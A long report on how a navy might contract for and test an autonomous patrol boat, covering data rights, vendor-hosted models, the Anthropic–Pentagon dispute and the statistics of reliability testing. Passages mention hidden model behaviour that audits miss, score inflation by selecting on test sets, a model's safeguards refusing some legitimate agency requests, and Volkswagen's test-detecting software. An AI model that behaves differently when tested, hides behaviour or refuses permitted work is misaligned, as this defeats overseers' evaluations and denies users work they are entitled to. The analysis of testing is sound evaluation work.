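Prototype agreements are a type of "other transaction", which Pentagon policy has favoured since 2025. They fall outside the standard clauses, so the navy and the vendor write their own terms on data. They could agree that navy engineers will sit with the vendor's developers every Thursday and read the bug reports, which no standard clause provides. But if they sign an agreement that omits source code, no default category would apply to it. According to Burr, the November 2025 manual on contractor data covers these agreements too, so officials should at least be planning what they want the vendor to deliver. They should do this before the prototype works, because the navy will have little bargaining power once it depends on the boat.

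### Contractors who work for the testers

Government test teams often hire engineering firms, particularly for work on machine learning. A vendor may be comfortable letting naval officers read its code but much less willing to show it to a private firm, whose next client could be one of the vendor's competitors.

For software with restricted rights, the rules allow access by a "covered Government support contractor". The main purpose of the firm's contract must be to give the government independent advice or technical help in managing and overseeing a programme, not to supply a product. The firm may not be affiliated with the programme's main contractor, a direct subcontractor, or any direct competitor of either in that kind of product. Its contract must also include a clause limiting what it does with other companies' information. A contractor that analyses the boat's test results for the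 navy would probably qualify. A company that sells its own collision-avoidance software would not. That restriction is reasonable, but it excludes many of the people who know most about the subject.

A firm that doesn't meet this definition may still be able to see the software under a service contract "to diagnose and correct deficiencies", which covers a lot of testing. The navy must tell the vendor, and the firm must sign the government's standard nondisclosure agreement unless its contract includes the same protective clause. Under that agreement, the firm may use the software only for the named contract, may not decompile it (turn the compiled program back into something readable), and must destroy its copies within 30 days of the agreement's end. The vendor can sue the firm directly if it breaks these terms. Under the 2025 clause, a vendor could also require a support contractor to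 sign a nondisclosure agreement with the vendor itself.

If the navy has government-purpose rights, it can give the software even to the vendor's competitor for government work, as long as the competitor is bound by similar limits. Sharing commercial software is harder, because the support-contractor rule covers technical data about commercial products but not commercial software itself. Whether the navy can share the software depends entirely on the vendor's licence, and vendors rarely write their usual licence with an outside test laboratory in mind.

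### Navigation code and a target recogniser

Suppose the patrol boat's vendor spent four years writing the navigation code with its own money, and sells it to ferry companies. The navy then pays the vendor to add a target recogniser, a program that picks out fast attack craft from ordinary harbour traffic. The vendor starts with a ship detector it had already trained on 90,000 of its own images. It trains the detector further on 20,000 navy images and writes new code to connect it to the boat's cameras.

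| Part | Who paid | The navy's default right | Who may look inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation code | Vendor | The vendor's usual licence | Only the vendor's staff, unless the licence provides otherwise |
| The same code, if the vendor had written it only for armed forces | Vendor | Restricted rights | Navy staff and qualifying support contractors, if the vendor delivers the source code |
| New code for the cameras | Navy | Unlimited rights | Anyone the navy chooses, if the vendor delivers the source code |
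| Tuned recogniser | Both | Probably government-purpose rights, though the vendor may claim its usual licence applies | Navy staff and, for government work, outside firms, if the vendor delivers the model |
| The vendor's 90,000 images | Vendor | Unclear | Only the vendor's staff, unless the contract requires delivery or inspection |
| The navy's 20,000 images | Navy | They are the navy's own | Anyone the navy chooses |

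Lawyers could argue over how to classify the recogniser, because the definitions in the regulation cover programs, source code, algorithms, manuals and databases, but don't mention trained models. A computer program is a set of "instructions, rules, or routines" that can make a computer do something. A computer database is a collection of data that a computer can process, and it doesn't count as software. The recogniser's model file is a list of numbers that does nothing by itself, so it resembles a database. But when a program multiplies those numbers by the pixels of a photograph, they determine whether the boat reports a target, so they can also be described as rules.

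The label matters most for the original detector, which the vendor trained at its own expense. If that model is non-commercial software, the navy's restricted rights allow it to run the model on only one computer at a time. If the model is technical data (recorded scientific or technical information), the navy gets "limited rights", which sharply restrict disclosure outside the government but allow use throughout it on any number of computers, so a tester could run the model on forty at once.

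Tuning also undermines the rule about the smallest separable part. Ordinary tuning slightly changes every number in the model, so nobody can point to the part that the navy paid for. That suggests mixed funding, which would give the navy government-purpose rights in the whole recogniser. Some tuning methods leave the original numbers alone and store the changes in a small extra file. The navy could then have unlimited rights in that file, but the file is useless without the original model.

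The vendor could also argue that retraining the recogniser was a minor modification, so it is still commercial software under the usual licence. Under the 2025 clause, a modification is minor if it doesn't significantly alter the software's non-governmental function or is of a type "customarily provided in the commercial marketplace", and vendors routinely retrain ship detectors on a customer's pictures. The navy would answer that telling missile boats from ferries is hardly a civilian function. I expect the navy's argument is stronger, but the definition was written with ordinary programs in mind and doesn't settle the question.

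The vendor's 90,000 images raise a similar problem. They aren't software, because the definition of software excludes databases. They may be technical data, though a lawyer could dispute whether a snapshot of a harbour is information "of a scientific or technical nature". How they are classified matters less than the fact that the contract doesn't require the vendor to deliver them. The navy can't use deferred ordering to get them, because they already existed, and the vendor may have licensed some of them from port authorities on terms that forbid sharing. The navy may get no more than an afternoon at the vendor's offices, looking through a few hundred night scenes.

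### Models that the vendor hosts

Unlike the software discussed so far, many of the largest AI models stay on the vendor's computers. The customer sends questions to the model and gets answers back, but receives no copy of it. A patrol boat out of satellite range could hardly steer this way, but its operators ashore might use such a model to summarise the boat's reports or suggest where to search next.

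The navy is then buying a service, and the categories of rights help little because it receives no copy of the software to which they could apply. The vendor may replace the model overnight. It may also see the test questions, and if it does, the navy's test dataset is no longer independent after its first use. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the US military has limited capacity to oversee the models and data behind its decisions because it mostly rents its AI. It also points out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform, although taxpayers funded its development.

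Hosting arrangements, however, differ a good deal in ways that matter to testers. The best public description of one is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes block uses the company considers harmful. In 2025 that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

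The Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, on other companies' platforms. Anthropic had no access to the model after supplying it, so it couldn't see the department's questions, change the model or shut it down. Each new version was a whole new model, and the department and outside cloud companies ran security tests and their own evaluations before it went into use. They gave the model prompts that resembled real work and compared its answers with human answers and reference results. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluations.

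For a tester, that is fairly good black-box access. The model doesn't change, the vendor can't watch the test, and the buyer decides what to ask. The access doesn't include the training data or the development records.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's policy for defence customers ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive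 systems.

The dispute was over how the department could use Claude, not how it could test it. The department was already evaluating each Claude model before deployment, with the two prohibitions in place. If Anthropic had signed, officers could have used Claude for more purposes, but the new clause would not have given testers access to any training documents. A vendor could equally do the reverse, handing over its entire model for inspection but forbidding the navy to connect it to a gun.

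Terms on use can still conflict with terms on testing. To find out whether a model can safely direct an armed boat, testers have to let it direct one, at least in a simulator. A loosely worded ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover simulated tests too, so a carefully written contract would exempt testing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the company based its limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

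The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, objected that Anthropic had suggested officials call it in real time to ask for an exception. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that it might contain hidden biases or Anthropic might disable it during a war.

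The first of these reasons raises a serious question about who governs the use of force, which tests can't settle. The memo's claims are technical, and the evidence for them is uneven. The government produced no evidence that Anthropic could disable a model already in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The worry about a future version is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains each new model from its own data and to its own design, and testing can miss hidden behavior, as it often did in the AuditBench experiments. But that is a reason to test every company's next model more rigorously, not only Anthropic's.

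Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the designation made under a procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The judge also noted that the official record contained no explanation of why testing before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases.

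On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority read the law to mean that a supplier can be a risk if it might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever its motives. They accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and held that the department can't rely forever on models "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms.

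The Pentagon may therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when his article appeared.

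The Pentagon has signed agreements with other AI companies that, according to Toh and Mullins, appear to give it more control over how it uses the models in military operations. But permission to use a model for anything lawful doesn't entitle the navy to see the training data or to get a warning before the vendor replaces the model.

The appeals court's ruling could also make vendors less frank. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A vendor that knows its recogniser fails in fog might now be reluctant to write "not for use in fog" into the licence. It can still put the warning in the manual, where it doesn't restrict use, so the navy's testers should look there.

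## How much a successful acceptance test proves

Suppose the navy's contract requires the patrol boat to complete 30 missions before the navy pays, and the boat completes all 30 without a failure. A failure is anything the navy couldn't tolerate on a real patrol, such as a collision, a pass within 50 metres of an anchored skiff, or a breakdown that requires a tow. The vendor can truthfully advertise a 100 percent success rate, but the navy wants to know how the boat will perform over the next few thousand missions.

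### What a run of clean missions shows

Let p be the probability that the boat fails on any one mission. It succeeds with probability 1 − p, and if one mission has no bearing on the next, it gets through n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad boat can be lucky, so the navy has to decide how much luck to allow for. The usual choice is 5 percent. The navy then needs enough missions that a boat with an unacceptable failure probability would get through all of them no more than 5 percent of the time:

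(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, n must be at least about 3/p.

If the navy will accept at most one failure in 1,000 missions, the exact formula gives 2,995 missions without a failure. For one failure in 10,000, it gives about 30,000. One boat sailing one mission a day would need more than eight years to complete 2,995 missions and 82 years to complete 30,000.

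People call this "95 percent confidence". It means that if the failure rate were worse than the limit, the chance of such a clean run would be at most 5 percent, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars. It doesn't mean that the boat is 95 percent likely to be good, because that probability also depends on what the navy had reason to believe before the test.

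Thirty clean missions show, at the same level of confidence, only that the boat fails on fewer than about one in ten missions. A boat that fails on one mission in 100 has a 74 percent chance (0.99^30) of completing 30 without a failure. The table gives the chance of 30 clean missions for boats with higher and lower failure rates.

| True failure rate | 30 missions | 300 missions | 3,000 missions |
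|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

The 30-mission test catches very unreliable boats, and a new product may well be very unreliable. But a boat that fails on one mission in 100 passes the test about three times out of four, and a fleet of 30 such boats, each sailing 100 missions a year, would have about 30 failures a year.

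### When the boat fails once

If the navy is willing to accept a boat that fails once during the test, it needs a longer test, because an unreliable boat could then pass with either no failures or one. The probability of at most one failure in n missions is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the probability of failure on each mission. To keep that at or below 5 percent when p is at the limit of one in 1,000, the navy needs about 4,740 missions, or about 6,300 if it will accept two failures.

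The navy has to choose among these rules before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 clean missions, sees one failure along the way, and agrees to carry on to 4,740. A boat that fails once in 1,000 missions now has a 5 percent chance of passing the first stage cleanly and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing after the extension, so the true risk of accepting such a boat is 7.6 percent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten road tests of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. It makes the general point that anyone who wants to guarantee a maximum error rate has to take the stopping rule into account.

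If something goes wrong during the test, the vendor will want to repair it, and the boat will then finish the test running different software from what it started with. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They argue that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. A cautious navy would therefore restart its count of failure-free running time after each repair.

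### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula assumes that the missions are independent. Suppose the boat fails whenever there is a low swell from the south-west, which happens on one evening in 20, and never fails otherwise. If the testers make 40 runs past the skiff on 40 different evenings, the boat has a 13 percent chance of passing them all. If they make all 40 on one evening, it has a 95 percent chance, because the runs share the same swell conditions and so count as one trial.

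It also assumes that the testers run the boat in the conditions it will meet in real use, and in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) expect the right proportions for autonomous systems to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary". An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions that suit the boat least. The result also covers only the software version used in the test missions.

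Finally, the testers have to notice every failure. If the boat passes the skiff at 15 metres in the dark and nobody measures the distance, the run is recorded as a success. If observers catch only half the failures, 2,995 apparently clean missions support a limit of one failure in 500 missions instead of one in 1,000. The boat's own log won't show the close pass if the software never detected the skiff, so the testers need an independent record, such as one from a satellite receiver on the skiff.

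### The same fault in every boat

A trial of one boat also can't show whether boats in a fleet will fail separately or together. Suppose 30 boats go out every night, and each fails on one night in 1,000. If the causes are faults such as corroded connectors, the boats fail independently. The navy then has a failure on about 11 nights a year, has two boats fail on the same night about once in six years, and practically never loses all 30 together. If the cause is instead a rare satellite signal that the software mishandles, and all 30 boats receive it at once, the whole fleet fails together once every 2.7 years on average, with no failures in between. Each boat has the same failure rate in both cases, and the same chance of passing the acceptance test.

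Software faults tend towards the second pattern. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that hardware wears out or breaks, but a software fault is present from the first day and produces an error whenever an input triggers it. Every copy of the program has the same faults. The same goes for learned behaviour. Thirty human helmsmen from the same school would not all overlook the same kind of skiff, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines which share both design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly simultaneously across a force.

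In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and went into idle, leaving them dead in the water where they could endanger other vessels in the exercise. Sailors worked through the night and were still towing boats at nine the next morning, according to Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, and Anduril describes test failures in general as a natural and intentional part of its work. A software fault, a bad command sent to every boat or a lost network link could each have caused this. A test with one boat might have revealed any of them, but it would not have shown what it takes to recover 30.

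A navy could try to protect itself by buying software from several vendors. Engineers have studied a stricter version of this idea, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't, it could be anything from zero to about 1 percent. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An unlit wooden skiff, for example, is hard for any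 vendor's software. A mixed fleet is still safer from simultaneous failure than a uniform one, but nobody can calculate in advance how much safer.

### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Civil aviation software must meet far stricter reliability requirements than any navy sets for a patrol boat. Butler and Finelli consider a typical one, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy of such a system until it failed would wait 10 billion hours on average, or more than 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years, and a single failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

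Engineers repair faults as they find them, so a program at the end of testing is better than its test record. Statisticians have models that extrapolate this improvement, and Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the first program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. Even if that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

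Littlewood and Strigini show why testing and repair bring diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures turn up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so each one takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In test data from a command and control system, engineers needed almost 12 times as much running time to increase the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

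As a rule of thumb, if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failure. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours. Better mathematics would not help, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

Standards bodies have recognized for decades that very high software reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidance for airliner software of their day, which set no numerical limits on software errors because no available method could confirm them, and relied on good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most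 critical systems, while acknowledging that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way.

A patrol boat doesn't need to meet an airliner's reliability requirement. If the requirement is one failure in 1,000 missions, the navy's problem is the money and years that testing takes, and there are several proposals for reducing both.

### Getting by with fewer missions

One proposal is to require less reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because forces give up some safety from faults, which favours simple and conservative designs, in exchange for safety from the enemy, which favours sophisticated ones. If the navy accepts one failure in 100 missions, it needs only 299 missions without a failure, which ten boats could complete in a month. Accepting that rate may be sensible in a war,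 when the alternative is sending a crew. But navies spend most of their time at peace, and the people in the skiff do not benefit from the trade. A failure rate that is tolerable for a single boat may also be intolerable if all the failures happen on one night, which would do the most harm in wartime.

Simulation could shorten testing much more. A computer that can run 1,000 patrols a night would finish the navy's 2,995 in three nights. When Zhao and colleagues wrote, Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Butler and Finelli accept that running tests faster than real time can work for slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could meet even the aviation requirement. A flight control program receives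 ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time. They add that testers must also decide whether each output is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A simulator can measure the distance to every skiff automatically, but a person may have to judge whether a turn in heavy traffic was good seamanship.

The larger problem is that simulated missions show only how the boat performs in a simulated sea. If drifting nets turn up on one patrol in 200 and the simulator contains none, the boat could complete a million simulated patrols without a fault and still fail every time it meets a real net. Betschinske and colleagues find that models of sensors, vehicles and surroundings aren't yet accurate enough to replace road tests, and that small inaccuracies can grow as they pass through the system. Replaying recorded sensor data is more realistic, and companies already do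 it when only the software has changed. But moving a camera changes the images the software receives, so recordings from one hull may not suit another. The navy also needs the vendor to provide a way to feed recordings into the software.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that software can pass a severe test and still fail under easier conditions. A cable that holds ten tonnes will hold two, so mechanical engineers often save time by testing a part under more stress than it will ever meet. Software fails on particular, unobvious combinations of events, so a boat that copes with 50 vessels in a gale may still hit one skiff in a flat calm. Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing useful for finding faults but not for estimating how often those faults will cause failures.

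A statistical method called importance sampling avoids part of this problem. Testers run the dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real life, then give those runs less weight when calculating the failure rate. The method works only if they know how common each condition is and which conditions are dangerous. Researchers use it in simulations, but Betschinske and colleagues could not find anyone who had combined it with real road tests, where a single route involves too many variables to describe.

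Testers can also learn more from each run by recording how close the boat came to the skiff. They fit a curve to the smallest distances and estimate how often the distance would reach zero. Studies of road traffic have predicted collision rates this way from far less driving than a pass-or-fail count would need. The predictions agreed with accident statistics, though they depended heavily on the choice of danger measure. The method suits a navy with little access, because an observer can measure distances from outside. However, it treats a collision as an extreme near miss. If the boat passes most skiffs at a safe distance but completely fails to detect one in 500, testers can't predict that failure from the distances on the good runs.

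Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they reviewed can fully replace driving on real roads. Their conclusion is more persuasive because Continental, a large supplier to carmakers, funded the work and would have gained from the opposite conclusion.

### Counting knowledge as missions

The calculations so far ignore what the navy knew about the boat before the test. Bayesian statistics allows the navy to start from what it already has reason to believe and to update that belief with each mission. The navy expresses its starting belief, called the prior, as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. Statisticians usually use beta distributions for this kind of problem because updating them only requires addition. A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + failures, b + successes).

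The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from zero to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean missions it becomes Beta(1, 1 + n), and the probability that the true rate is below one in 1,000 is 1 − 0.999^(n+1). That probability reaches 95 percent after 2,994 clean missions, one fewer than before. If the navy starts with Beta(1, 2000) instead, it needs only 995 clean missions to reach 95 percent.

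A Beta(1, 2000) prior has the same effect as a uniform prior plus 1,999 clean missions that were never sailed, so the test can be 1,999 missions shorter. Before the first trial, a navy that adopts this prior is already 86 percent sure that the boat meets the requirement. Using it is harmless if that belief is sound, but a boat that actually fails once in 1,000 missions has a 37 percent chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 5 percent for the longer one.

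Freeman and Wach propose using this method to measure the value of access. They expect, though they did not test this, that testers will need fewer trials as they gain access first to the model, then to the training data and algorithms, and finally to the engineering models of the whole system. In their illustration, they start by guessing that a detector succeeds 40 percent of the time when the true rate is 70 percent, and successive tests steadily move the estimate toward the true rate. When failures are rare, a wrong guess takes much longer to correct, because good and bad boats both complete most missions without a failure.

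Zhao and colleagues worry about a different weakness. Nobody knows enough about a new vehicle to specify a complete curve, and an assessor who picks one for convenience adds assumptions without noticing. They ask the assessor for a more modest statement, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the failure rate is no worse than one in 10,000", and calculate with the least favourable curve that fits it.

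An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the boat meets the stricter goal starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each clean mission raises the odds slightly, and about 830 are enough to support the limit of one in 1,000. An assessor who is only 10 percent sure needs about 5,700, nearly twice the number in the ordinary calculation. For self-driving cars, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that showing a car to be as safe as a human driver would take 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues find that a 90 percent prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver cuts the figure to 69 million, while a 10 percent belief raises it to 476 million.

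A failure can also eliminate the saving in test miles. With a stricter limit and one fatality, their method requires 3.9 billion miles under the strong prior, more than three times as many as under a uniform prior.

### What could justify the prior

The navy can best justify counting 1,999 missions it hasn't sailed if somebody else has sailed them. If the vendor's logs show 1,999 patrols with the same version of the software, on a similar hull and in similar waters, with no failures and no gaps in the numbering, the navy can reasonably count them as trials. To check this, it needs the logs themselves, because the vendor's forty-page summary might leave out patrols that failed.

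A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company whose method has succeeded on all n of its past projects. If we start from ignorance, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or 92 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two programs are. Betschinske and colleagues raise the same problem with cars, where a small design change can alter behaviour considerably. Because there is no standard method for turning knowledge of earlier products into a prior, they recommend a uniform prior, with which the navy would again need 2,994 missions.

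Engineers can be more confident in a small, simple safety program, such as one that stops the boat when radar shows anything within 100 metres, because they can check it by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could support confidence in the whole vehicle. To quantify it, they would calculate what proportion of programs checked equally thoroughly turned out to be free of dangerous faults after years of use. Armed forces already rely on analysis where they cannot test enough. Sparrow and colleagues note that armed forces field munitions after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in 10 million, although nobody could test enough munitions to confirm it.

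Evidence from reading the boat's source code is harder to convert into a number of missions. Suppose the testers find the instruction that sends the boat back to full speed when no operator answers, and the vendor corrects it. The correction improves the boat, but there is no accepted formula for deciding whether a week of code review counts as 500 missions or 50. The navy should also expect some of what it reads to count against the boat. Testers who find almost no anchored vessels in the training data have good reason to become less confident and ask for more trials, as the 10 percent assessor does. Access to the code and data can therefore reduce the number of trials a good boat needs, provided the calculation also allows it to increase the number for a bad one.

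The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes another project that Freeman later led on testing such systems. One part of the project developed a way to choose each next test by weighing its cost against the remaining uncertainty, using an autonomous car as the trial case. This could save money by replacing some realistic tests with cheap, rough ones. But the method is for choosing among tests and doesn't quantify the value of seeing the training data.

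In another part of the project, the team built a tool called CODEX, which lists the combinations of conditions in a set of training data and shows which ones are missing. Models performed more erratically on test examples whose combinations were missing from the training data than on those whose combinations it covered. This suggests that testers could use the training data to decide where to send the patrol boat, without having to express a belief as a number.

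Suppose the data contain almost no fog, fog occurs on 2 percent of missions, and the testers have convinced themselves that the boat fails only in fog. To keep failures below one in 1,000 missions overall, the boat must fail on fewer than one foggy mission in 20. The testers can establish that with 59 failure-free runs in fog instead of 2,995 in all weather. But if the boat also fails once in 500 clear nights, for a reason nobody found in the files, the 59 runs in fog won't reveal it.

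## Whether a test result holds in other conditions and for later versions

The navy has to judge how far a test result extends to other conditions and to later versions of the software. The 59 runs in fog show how one version behaves in fog, but not how it behaves off a rocky coast in December, and the vendor will replace that version in March.

### Covering the conditions

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense uses "coverage" to mean the range of conditions under which testers understand how a system behaves. Forty runs past the skiff on similar nights show how much the passing distance varies but add almost nothing to coverage. Programmers use "code coverage" to mean the share of a program's instructions that a test has executed. A boat's software could execute every instruction on a calm afternoon, so full code coverage doesn't mean that anyone has tested the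 boat in fog.

Suppose the testers list ten conditions that might affect the boat, such as light, visibility, wave height, traffic and the type of vessel ahead, and give each one four settings. For light, these could be day, dusk, moonlit night and dark night. That makes 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 40 runs a night, the testers would need about 72 years to try each combination once. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations. Just fifteen conditions with four settings each give more than a billion, and twenty give more than a trillion.

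Combinatorial testing requires far fewer runs by assuming that most faults appear when one or two conditions take particular settings, regardless of the other conditions. For example, the boat might miss anchored vessels on dark nights in any weather. Ten conditions with four settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each run covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so the testers need at least 16 runs. A computer can find a list of about 30 runs that covers all 720.

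Some faults appear only when three conditions occur together. If the boat misses the skiff only when it is at anchor, on a dark night, in a long swell, a list of 30 runs has roughly a 40 percent chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three conditions takes at least 64 runs and usually more than 100. Most pairs of conditions also appear only once or twice in the 30 runs, so the tests can easily miss a fault that a pair triggers only half the time.

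A more serious weakness is that the testers have to choose the ten conditions. They will naturally pick ones that are hard for a human helmsman, but the software may depend on something else. It might, for example, lose track of a vessel whenever the lights of a town shine behind it. If the testers hold all 30 runs in open water, they will cover all 720 combinations without ever testing that condition. Physics helps engineers predict how an engine will behave between the points they have tested, but the guidebook warns that learned components may have no such underlying model. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it harder to generalise from any one test.

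Testers can partly protect themselves against the effects of conditions they haven't listed by running the trials in several harbours, borrowing skiffs of different colours, and recording as much as possible about each run. When a run goes badly, they can repeat it with one change at a time until they find the cause. The Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled systems also suggests two ways to measure whether a test is adequate: comparing the test data with the training data, and comparing the combinations of features in the test data with those in the operational environment. The navy could make the second comparison using its own patrol records, but it needs access to the training data for the first.

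### Why testers withhold a dataset

Even in conditions the testers covered, a product can do better in the test than in use. The simplest reason is that the developer trained the software on some of the test data. If a recogniser identifies 80 percent of vessels in new pictures and 99 percent in pictures it was trained on, and 30 percent of the test pictures come from its training data, it will score about 86 percent on the test.

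To guard against test results that hold only in familiar conditions, the Pentagon's manual uses separate datasets for training, tuning, shared testing and independent testing. It bars the use of training data to evaluate operational performance. The tuning data come from the same population as the training data, so they can't show how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. To show that, the independent test set must represent real operations, allow for false or faulty inputs, and include examples unlike the training data.

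A developer who can see scores on the shared test dataset will use them to choose between versions, which can inflate the submitted version's score even though the developer doesn't train on the dataset. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions of the recogniser, each of which is right 90 percent of the time and makes different mistakes. On a shared set of 200 pictures, luck will spread their scores by a few points, and the best will typically score about 94 percent. If the vendor submits that version, it has falsified nothing, but the same version will score only about 90 percent on pictures the vendor has never seen.

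An independent dataset also becomes less useful as the vendor sees more of it. If the navy sends the vendor the 15 pictures that the recogniser got wrong, the vendor will fix those 15 errors, and the next score will rise whether or not the recogniser has improved on anything else. The navy can reduce this problem by reporting the kind of mistake ("small craft against a lit shore") and withholding the pictures. The manual allows the independent set to grow over time but doesn't require it. New pictures would let testers retire those they have had to reveal.

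A rule that the training and test sets share no examples still allows near-duplicates. Two frames taken a second apart from the same video count as different examples, but a model trained on one will do well on the other. The navy would get a better test by collecting its pictures in harbours and on dates that don't appear in the vendor's data.

Trials at sea need similar precautions. A vendor that has practised for months on the navy's usual range may have tuned the boat to the local currents, the buoys and the breakwater's radar echo. When the vendor's staff run the demonstration, they can also wipe salt off a lens between runs or restart the software when it behaves oddly. Good engineers would do both without thinking of it as cheating, but a tired crew on a real patrol may do neither. The testers should therefore forbid such help or count each instance of it.

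### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen went much further and deliberately made its cars behave differently in tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so these signals form a recognisable pattern. The software ran the emissions controls fully when it detected this pattern and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

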